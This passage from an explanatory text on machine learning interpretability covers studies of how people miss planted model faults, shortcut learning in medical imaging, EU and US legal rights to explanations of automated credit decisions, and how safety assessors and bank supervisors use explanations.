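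Realistic faults are hard to plant. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that a planted fault must be easy enough for the model to pick up but should also look natural. A hospital tag meets both conditions better than the striped pattern that Adebayo and colleagues also used. Real shortcuts may be subtler than these, and the experiments would then make explanations look better than they are. But a doctor who knows the field might notice more than the volunteers did.

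### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

Developers are the most likely to use these tools to look for faults. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), which Caruana co-wrote, tested 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six used an additive model, and five used SHAP with boosted trees. Both models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

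The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as developers sometimes do when values are missing. The charts then showed a sharp rise in predicted income at exactly 38. Four of the 11 data scientists questioned it. Another said they didn't know the reason, but "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names.

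On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. Most of the time, they found one of two problems that hardly required the charts: whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and whether 20 wrong predictions were enough to show how to improve it. Yet the data scientists rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

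A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience gave similar results. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but no less confidence that the explanations were reasonable, and few voiced any suspicion. About two thirds of all participants rated the models highly for readiness to deploy. One person who saw genuine charts explained that widowed people earn more because they are more likely to inherit.

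People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and they found the work less demanding. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, but it doesn't show that readers will recognise a fault when they see it. The spike at 38 was as easy to see in the additive model as the asthma effect was in Caruana's model.

Explanations may even make developers less careful. In a preregistered experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 practitioners questions about a data set and a model. Those who had charts from an additive model or SHAP took about a fifth as long as those without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive versions of the tools didn't help. The researchers think people stop once they find an answer that seems good enough, and that they find one sooner with a chart. Experience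 with machine learning didn't prevent this. In an exploratory analysis, people who were more sceptical and less confident tended to give more accurate answers.

### Knowing what to expect

The people who found the asthma rule, the snow and the message headers could all say in plain words what the model was using, and they had a firm idea of what it should have used. Someone who believes that asthma is dangerous will object to a rule that implies the opposite. But few people have any prior belief about 38-year-olds, and a reader can invent a reason for almost any pattern. The researchers in the pneumonia project could also ask doctors who knew how hospitals had treated the patients.

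A hospital could ask its doctors to write down, before they see a model, whether each feature should raise or lower the risk. Someone would then have to investigate every curve that goes the other way. This should catch faults like the asthma rule, but not a curve that goes in the expected direction for the wrong reason.

Reading a whole model is practical only if it is fairly small. The pneumonia data had 46 features, which a few doctors could discuss in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model with 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they presented only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. That may be enough to explain those three predictions, but a dangerous curve could easily remain unread among the other terms.

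### X-rays without lungs

Image models can rely on features that have no name and don't show up in a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which type of scanner had taken the X-ray. This could happen if one scanner took most of the images of emergency patients. The scanner may affect every part of the image, leaving no particular region for a heat map to highlight.

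Testing a model on data from other hospitals can expose such a shortcut without anyone having to guess what it is. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, and found that performance varied. The test can't find a fault that is present in all the hospitals' data, and a bad result doesn't show what went wrong.

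Testers can get more specific evidence by masking, which means blacking out the part of the image that doctors need for a diagnosis and checking whether the model can still make one. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of Truth* (2025) with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish data set. They trained one version of a network on full images, others on images of the lungs alone, and others on images with the lungs removed.

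For fluid around the lungs, every version had a ranking accuracy of at least 0.85 on images masked in the same way as its training images. For pneumonia, a network trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle around the lungs masked reached 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60, so these facts alone don't account for the 0.74. The network trained on full images also did better when the researchers removed the lungs than when they removed everything else.

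Some signs of disease might be visible outside the lungs, so the researchers asked a radiology resident to diagnose images with the lungs masked out. He found two of the 35 conditions present. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask had removed only the lungs. His missing the other 33 makes it much more likely that the networks were using something with no medical meaning.

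The researchers then tested the networks on full images from another data set. For fluid around the lungs, the network trained without the area in the rectangle fell to 0.58, close to chance, which suggests that its shortcut worked only in the original data. The network trained on full images fell to 0.72. But a network trained on the lungs alone fell to 0.53, so a poor result on outside data doesn't prove that a model relied on a shortcut.

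Sourget and colleagues also used SHAP to look for the shortcuts, and found that the network treated both the heart itself and pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart. This is useful because a doctor can see at once that a pacemaker doesn't enlarge the heart, and a developer can look for other X-rays that contain one. But when the lungs were missing, SHAP highlighted patches at the edge of the image, and nobody could see why they mattered.

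Both methods can also miss a fault. In a second experiment, researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose it partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Without the disc, the networks did little better than guessing or worse, as they should have, and SHAP highlighted the disc among other areas. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the healthy or only the diseased images, the ranking accuracy of a network trained on the disc alone rose to 1.0. The network was responding to size, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Disc size varies between populations, so such a network could be less accurate for groups with few people in the training data, even though it uses the right part of the eye.

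## What the law requires to be explained

A person turned down by a model usually can't rerun it to check for a fault, as a developer can, and knows only what the company tells her. The European Union and the United States both give her some right to reasons, but their rules differ on when she has that right and how much she learns.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, set out the main European rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, automatically scored her as not creditworthy enough. CK asked how her score had been calculated. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved"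 in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information. The company challenged the order in court. It had already told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it argued that anything more was a trade secret. The court ruled against the company in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the company had done enough, even though it had told CK nothing new.

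CK then sued the city. The second court saw signs that the company's account was false, because the account suggested CK's credit standing was very good. The court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the account.

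The second court asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires. On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She needs this explanation to use her GDPR rights to give her view of an automated decision and to contest it. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, and the company must provide it even if its model is complicated.

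Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough, because the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for surrogate models, because a surrogate that reaches the same score by a different calculation describes a procedure that nobody applied to the customer. A transparent model avoids this problem. The Court objected to complex formulas, but a lender that uses a short point score could probably comply by sending the customer her completed score card.

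A company that wants to protect a trade secret or other people's data must now show the information to the authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access that would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. CK may still never see the formula, but the authority or court must make that decision. It would also have to decide how much of the expert's list of scores to disclose, since the list contains other people's data. The same would apply to an explanation that showed a refused applicant the files of similar customers.

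Less than two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) sent the trade body for financial service providers a notice about what the judgment meant for credit scoring.

### When a score is itself a decision

CK's right depended on an earlier case about who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

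The CJEU held that a credit agency's score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases if the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first chance to interpret the GDPR's article on automated decisions.

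Besides creating a right to an explanation, the ruling means that the GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. German law at the time also allowed credit scoring only if the data used were demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method. That requirement resembles London's demand for proof, but a lender that meets it still has to explain its decisions.

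The Court set no numerical threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies. A bank whose staff follow the score 99% of the time is clearly covered, but one whose staff overrule it in a third of cases may not be. Two of the ten clinicians who estimated fetal age agreed with the model every time. If a loan officer always agreed with the score, it would in effect determine the outcome, even if the officer formally made the decision. But a bank could try to avoid the rule by having staff occasionally overrule the score.

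### Rights that cover decisions made by people

Two newer European laws make that harder, because they also apply when a person makes the final decision with a model's help.

The new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, when a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her, where applicable, that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how she can contest the decision.

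Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a person affected by certain decisions can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the article's wording. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for choosing job applicants as well as for credit scoring. Systems under the annex's second point, which concerns critical infrastructure, are excluded. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her this right.

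Article 86 is less useful to patients. It applies to systems listed in Annex III, which include those for emergency triage, but a model that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under a different annex. A patient therefore couldn't use Article 86 to ask why a sepsis model of that kind had failed to raise an alert.

### Whether the 2026 delay covers Article 86

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

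The postponement doesn't cover Article 86. It applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under remedies, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The Omnibus doesn't change the article's wording either, since its amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95. The remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Before the change, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian government manual for consumers, gave the same date for Article 86.

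A lender could still argue that Article 86 does not yet give its customers any rights. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111 so that, for high-risk systems in use before Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to operators only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes organisations that use a system as well as those that sell it. Read literally, this would exempt nearly every credit-scoring system in use today, although public authorities would have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

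This argument has two good replies. The European Parliament and Council describe the exemption as a way to keep selling an existing system without extra requirements or certification, which has little to do with telling a customer why she was refused. The literal reading would also mean that Article 86 came into force with no systems to apply to. But the text doesn't settle the question, and until a court does, a refused borrower can more safely rely on the GDPR or, from November, the credit directive.

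### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US requirement that lenders give reasons is much older, and it applies whether or not they used a computer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet internal standards.

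The official commentary on Regulation B prioritizes accurate reasons over helpful ones. A lender must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant won't see why it is relevant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

For scoring systems, the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can, for example, compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose a US lender used the earlier loan formula, 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2, with amounts in thousands of dollars and a pass mark of zero. The applicant has an income of $30,000 and debts of $10,000. The average income and debts are $40,000 and $8,000 for all applicants, and $32,000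 and $6,000 for people who only just passed.

| Compared with | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4 | Income |
| People who only just passed | 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2 | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 | Debt |

Both answers are acceptable under the commentary. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives the same numbers as the first comparison, so a lender could use SHAP to pick its reasons. With 20 factors and only four reasons in the letter, the choice of comparison could determine whether the letter mentions the applicant's debts.

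The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, issued two circulars on algorithms. In the 2022 circular, the bureau stated that lenders may not use a complex model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations are approximations whose accuracy lenders must validate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In the 2023 circular, it added that ticking the closest reason on the bureau's sample form is not enough if it isn't the real reason.

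In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so anyone relying on the circulars should first check that they are still in force. Lenders must give applicants specific reasons either way, because the Act and Regulation B require it. The status of the circulars could affect how strictly the bureau checks the explanations that lenders produce with tools like SHAP.

### One refusal letter

Suppose an EU lender uses the same formula, with amounts in euros, and refuses an applicant with the same income and debts. It could write:

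> We have refused your application for a loan. A computer program made this decision from two facts: your income (€30,000 a year, from your application form) and your debts (€10,000, from a credit agency). We would have lent to you if your debts had been €5,000 or less with the same income, or if your income had been €40,000 or more with the same debts. If either figure is wrong or you disagree with the decision, you can tell us why and ask a member of staff to review it.

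This letter names the data and describes how different data would have changed the result, which are the two things the CJEU mentioned. It also covers the program's role and the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 requires. If a loan officer had made the final decision, the letter would have to explain what part the program played. To meet the credit directive, the lender might need to add a sentence about the risks of automated processing, such as the chance that a record is outdated.

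Suppose the €10,000 is the typing error from the earlier example, and the applicant really owes €1,000. She can see the wrong figure at once, and she can tell that it led to the refusal, since €1,000 is well below the €5,000 limit. A US notice could list only "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". That might make her suspicious, but she would have to find the wrong figure herself. If the lender used a credit report, US law entitles her to a free copy.

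### Which methods could produce such a letter

The lender could explain the same refusal with any of the methods described earlier.

| Method | What the applicant would read |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With debts of €5,000 or less, you would have got the loan. |
| SHAP | Compared with the average applicant, you lost 1 point for income and 0.4 for debts. |
| Anchor | We refuse everyone with an income of €30,000 or less and debts of €10,000 or more. |
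| Similar case | We also refused a customer with an income of €31,000 and debts of €9,500. |
| Transparent model | You get 1 point per €10,000 of income and lose 1 per €5,000 of debt. You need 2 points and have 1. |

All five statements are true. The SHAP numbers show which data counted, which suits the US rule, but the applicant can't work out from them what would have changed the result. From the anchor, she can tell that her case was not an exception, but not how far she was from getting the loan. The similar case gives her the least basis for challenging the decision, and the lender might have to ask an authority before sending it. She could use the last row to check the lender's arithmetic and to derive all the other statements except the SHAP numbers.

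A lender with a black-box model can't write the last row, and has to be careful with the first because "or less" implies that the model would also have accepted debts of €4,000 or €1,000. The lender could check this by running the model with debts from zero to €5,000 in steps of €100, which takes 51 runs and leaves the amounts in between untested. A monotonic constraint, which guarantees that lower debts never reduce the score, would make the check unnecessary. If the model has 20 features, the lender also has to decide which changes to mention, and the Court didn't say how many are enough.

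Sovrano and colleagues rated model-agnostic explainers with the AI Act's requirements in mind. They rated exact SHAP far above LIME at including the features that matter and leaving out the others, and both qualities help to explain the "main elements of the decision". But a tool that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can't describe the model's role in a bank's procedure, such as whether loan officers may overrule it and how often they do. A high rating from researchers also doesn't mean that a court would accept the explanation.

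### Explaining a decision and contesting it

BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, pressed for Article 86 while the EU was drafting the AI Act. It argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information people receive under the article must let them challenge decisions effectively. Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals do this, because a true counterfactual about income gives an applicant no reason to suspect that her debts were mistyped.

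Wachter and colleagues take the opposite view, that a counterfactual can help people contest a decision without knowing how the model works. The CJEU's judgment strengthens their case, because the Court pointed out that the GDPR gives people a separate right to see the data a company holds about them and to make sure the data are correct. Even if the counterfactual doesn't reveal the typing error, the applicant can find it in her data, have it corrected and ask for a new decision.

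This seems right for mistakes about one person, as long as the applicant asks for her data or the letter includes them. It works less well when the rule is at fault. The letter should list all the data used, since a true counterfactual can leave out a forbidden feature. Even a complete list wouldn't show whether the rule treats one group worse than another, because each applicant sees only her own result.

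She also has to trust whoever wrote the letter. CK received a simple account of her score, which the Vienna court had reason to think was untrue. A readable formula would have let her recalculate the score herself. With a black box, someone with access to the model would have to recalculate it for her. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand the information it needs.

The Omnibus may help with faults that affect whole groups. Under the revised Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation about AI systems through market surveillance authorities. But this power covers only documents produced under the AI Act, and most of the duties to produce them for high-risk systems have been postponed. These bodies may therefore find little documentation on credit scoring before December 2027.

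## What safety assessors and supervisors ask for

A refused applicant needs reasons for one decision, but a safety assessor has to judge a model before it has made any, and a bank supervisor has to judge how a bank controls all its models. In medicine, aviation, road transport and banking, the bodies that write the rules mostly want the developer to show that the system is safe enough for its purpose. An explanation can be part of that evidence, but these bodies rarely insist on a model that people can read.

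### What goes into a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim such as "this model is acceptably safe for advising doctors when to take adult patients off a ventilator". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones until a test, calculation or inspection can support each one, then argues that together they establish the original claim. An assessor then looks for steps that don't follow and evidence that is weaker than it seems.

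*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a machine learning model. Developers collect evidence at six stages: working out what the model has to do within the larger system, setting safety requirements, preparing the data, training the model, verifying it and installing it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians, puts the total at 34 pieces of evidence.

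The safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). A model is robust if it still performs well when its inputs vary. Under AMLAS, an explanation therefore counts only if it helps show that the model meets one of these requirements.

Yan Jia, John McDermid, Tom Lawton and Ibrahim Habli examined the use of explanations in a safety case in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), using a model that advises on taking patients off ventilators. They concluded that explanation methods can supply useful evidence but can't establish safety by themselves. Suppliers of health software to the NHS in England already have to write a safety case, and *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework for including explanations in that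 work.

How good an explanation has to be depends on when people use it. During development, an engineer can use a rough one to look for faults, because she can check any fault she suspects by running the model. At approval, the developer offers the explanation as evidence that a fault is absent, which is much harder to show. Once a hospital uses the model, any explanation on the screen is part of the system. If it persuades doctors to follow wrong advice, it must count as a hazard in the safety case. After an accident, investigators need to find out what the model did with one patient's data and whether other patients are at risk.

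### Does the model ignore the ward?

Suppose the ventilator model's inputs include the patient's ward. One ward takes mostly surgical patients, who recover quickly, so the model could learn to treat that ward as a sign of quick recovery. It might then give dangerous advice about a much sicker patient placed there because no other bed was free. The developer claims that the model ignores the ward.

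For this claim to hold, changing the ward code alone must never change the advice, and the model must not infer the ward from its other inputs.

The developer can prove the first part without any explanation by deleting the ward code and retraining the model. If the code has to stay, a transparent model that gives it a weight of zero is equally good proof, as long as the installed software uses the same formula. A SHAP attribution of zero is much weaker evidence. Suppose the model advises taking patients off the ventilator at a score of 65 or more, and gives these scores:

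| | Other wards | Surgical ward |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a breathing test | 40 | 50 |
| Passed the test | 70 | 60 |

A patient in the surgical ward who passed the test scores 60 and stays on the ventilator. In any other ward she would score 70 and come off it. But if SHAP starts from a patient in another ward who failed the test, switching to the surgical ward adds 10 points when the ward is changed before the test result and subtracts 10 when it is changed after. SHAP averages the two effects, so the ward's attribution is zero, even though she would have come off the ventilator in any other ward.

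The developer can test for this directly. With 12 wards and 5,000 past records, replacing each patient's ward with each of the other 11 takes 55,000 extra runs. A single change in the advice disproves the claim. If nothing changes, the 3/n bound described earlier limits the share of similar patients whose advice would change to about 6 in 10,000. A program that searches for counterfactuals can also try invented patients. Finding one whose advice depends on the ward disproves the claim, but finding none may only mean that the search was poor.

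The second part of the claim is harder to support, and deleting the ward code doesn't help. Staff in the surgical ward may order blood tests less often, so the number of tests could reveal the ward. The developer can train another model to predict the ward from the remaining inputs. If its predictions are accurate, the ventilator model might be using the same information. Example-based explanations could add to the suspicion if nearly all the past cases that the network treats as most similar come from one ward. With a transparent model, a doctor could see that the number of blood tests counts and might ask why.

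The most direct evidence would come from patients who were in the surgical ward only because other wards were full. If the model makes more mistakes about them than about similar patients in other wards, it is probably using the ward to make its predictions. Overall accuracy would reveal little about this, as with other shortcuts.

In this example, an explanation can disprove the claim much more easily than support it. A developer can still use SHAP to choose which inputs to test first, but should give the assessor the test results.

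### When US law lets doctors check the software themselves

In the United States, an explanation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of medical software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions that software advising health professionals must meet to not count as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgment without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

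For the last condition, the FDA recommends telling the professional which inputs the software needs, how the developer built and tested it (in plain language), which patients the data came from, and whether any of her own patient's data are missing. The FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable methods and applies the same recommendations to proprietary software. A transparent model would make the basis easier to review, but the guidance, which is not binding, doesn't call for one.

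One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram, based on the patient's records and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It fails the last condition because doctors can't tell which information it takes from the records, whether the training and test data were independent and representative, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. A feature attribution could help only with the third.

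By contrast, the FDA accepts a program that uses age and daily step counts to suggest follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease. The program shows each patient's figures beside those of similar patients and marks days with missing data. The comparison resembles an explanation by example, but the FDA also expects a plain summary of how the program analyses age and step counts.

An explanation can't exempt software from regulation if the decision is urgent, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA's concern is overreliance, which gets worse when people have to act quickly. A program that predicts the risk of future heart problems from a few ordinary measurements can be exempt, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours can't. The FDA also gives software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device, so an alert like Epic's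 would seem to count as one however well Epic explained it.

Software that fails these conditions can still reach the market, but the FDA regulates it as a device. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance. They ask for its logic only where that is available, which leaves room for black boxes.

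### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, treats explainability as one of the foundations of trustworthy AI, alongside assurance of the training process and an ethical assessment. Its 2024 concept paper covers both systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. The paper distinguishes the explanations that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need while they work.

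A heat map might help an engineer discover that a landing system recognises runways by their painted numbers. A pilot about to land has no use for the heat map, but a warning that the camera image is unlike anything in the system's training data could help her. EASA wants explanations for crews to be clear, relevant and early enough to act on. Its concept paper is guidance and doesn't require a transparent model.

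Two standards for road vehicles rely mainly on the safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, requires the manufacturer to make this argument but leaves the choice of technology open. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more generally and also calls for a safety case. Both allow neural networks, and an explanation may support the argument, but neither standard requires one.

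*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes an emergency brake that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres a second, so a driver can't review the reasons for braking before the car has to stop. An engineer might use explanations later to find out why the network classified a shadow as a person. But the assessor needs evidence that the system detects pedestrians and seldom brakes for shadows, as well as clear limits on where and when drivers can rely on it.

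### What bank supervisors accept

A bank that relies on models can lose money as well as treat its customers unfairly. In 2001 the committee that sets international banking standards warned that a black box that staff don't understand gives no confidence in a bank's credit ratings. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper, reviewed guidelines from five countries. Few of the guidelines mentioned explainability, but supervisors generally expected directors to understand the models well enough to challenge them, and independent reviewers to check that the design made sense.

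Under these guidelines, a model that is hard to explain tends to get a higher risk rating, which brings closer scrutiny. The demand for an explanation is therefore strongest for the models that are hardest to explain.

Banks often buy models whose suppliers won't reveal how they work. In a UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. Supervisors have responded differently. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a bought model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that reviewers may have to use the best information available. The 2011 US guidance allowed banks to rely more on comparisons with other models and on tests of how the output changes with the inputs. The Emirati rule comes closest to requiring a transparent model, though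 a bank might satisfy it with thorough documentation.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could let banks use a complex model that falls slightly short of explanation standards if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its output and be ready to switch it off. This proposal is close to London's position on medicine but sets more conditions.

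They propose a further limit for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, below 72.5% of what standard formulas give. If the standard formulas imply €100 million of capital and the bank's neural network implies €60 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. A stricter floor of 85% for complex models would raise that to €85 million. A floor limits the harm from a bad model even if nobody finds out what is wrong with it, much as a maximum dose on an infusion pump protects a patient.

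In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 text with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, says reviewers should check whether a model's design is sound and compare its predictions with what happened. It adds that the guidance sets no enforceable standards. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance is for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

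Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew the OCC's handbook on model risk. In that 2021 handbook, the OCC had told banks to decide whether hard-to-assess models were explainable enough for their use. US credit law still requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused.

OSFI, Canada's financial supervisor, added more guidance on explanations to the final version of its *Guideline E-23* after banks and other firms asked for it. The guideline applies from May 2027. OSFI expects each institution to decide how explainable a model must be, based on the model's purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers. Reviewers then check whether the model meets that level. Black boxes may need other controls, and an institution can approve a model with known weaknesses if it compensates for them or justifies the decision.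 OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline does not prohibit any type of model.

| Text | Transparent model required? | Explanation required? | Other evidence or controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, advice software | No | Yes, to avoid regulation as a device | Review as a device |
| EASA, concept paper | No | Yes, suited to each user | Assurance of training and testing |
| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Not as a general condition | A safety case |
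| Federal Reserve and other US agencies | No | No enforceable requirement | Sound design, comparison with outcomes |
| OSFI, E-23 | No | Yes, to a degree that depends on the use | Extra controls, limits on use, monitoring |

### When other evidence runs out

Assessors have the most reason to want to understand a system when its failures are too rare to test for. Engineers of large aircraft aim to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n bound, showing this from flight records alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers therefore also have to argue from what they know about the design.

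Assessors and supervisors may not need to understand all of a system. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* mentions an aerospace industry report whose recommendations cover interpretability and runtime assurance, which means checking a system's behaviour while it operates. For example, a simple program can monitor a neural network's output and hand control to a proven backup if the aircraft is about to leave safe limits. People then have to understand the simple program and the backup, but not the network. This works only if someone can write down the safe limits, as engineers can for the distance between two aircraft but doctors can't for a correct diagnosis. Doshi-Velez and Kim use much the same criterion for when people need interpretability.

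A safety case may also rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. That person needs something to check the advice against and enough time to do it, and the assessor should ask how many mistakes people actually catch. Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of patients. If doctors catch 90% of the errors, as the developer assumes, 0.2% of patients will receive the wrong treatment. If doctors catch only 40%, the figure is 1.2%, six times as high. Explanations did little to protect clinicians in the trial with a biased model, so an assessor shouldn't accept the developer's assumption just because the software displays an explanation. The FDA notes that developers may need to test their software with users.

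When conditions change, understanding how a model works matters mainly if outcomes take a long time to appear. A hospital learns within days whether its sepsis alerts have got worse, and can act without knowing why. A bank may wait years for loans to default. If it knows that its model relies heavily on applicants' time in their current job, it can tell immediately that a wave of layoffs will make the predictions less reliable. Monitoring can still be useful before the defaults arrive. OSFI lists repeated breaches of performance limits and excessive overrides among the reasons for retiring a model. Guidance for insurance supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, recommends that a system that can't cope with new conditions should fail safely or pass the decision to a person.

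After an accident, investigators can learn a lot from a black-box model if someone has kept the exact version and the patient's data. They can run it again, change one input at a time and see when the advice changes. OSFI expects banks to record each model's version and to keep retired models for a period, which would make this possible. Language models are harder to investigate because they generate words partly at random and may give different answers to the same input. An investigator may therefore also need a record of the random choices.

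Even after the developer finds the cause of an accident, the repair may be unsafe. With a readable model, the developer can change one weight, as with the asthma rule, and work out which patients the change affects. With a neural network, the developer usually has to retrain it, which may change its advice for patients who had nothing to do with the accident. The assessor then has to ask the developer to repeat many of the original tests.
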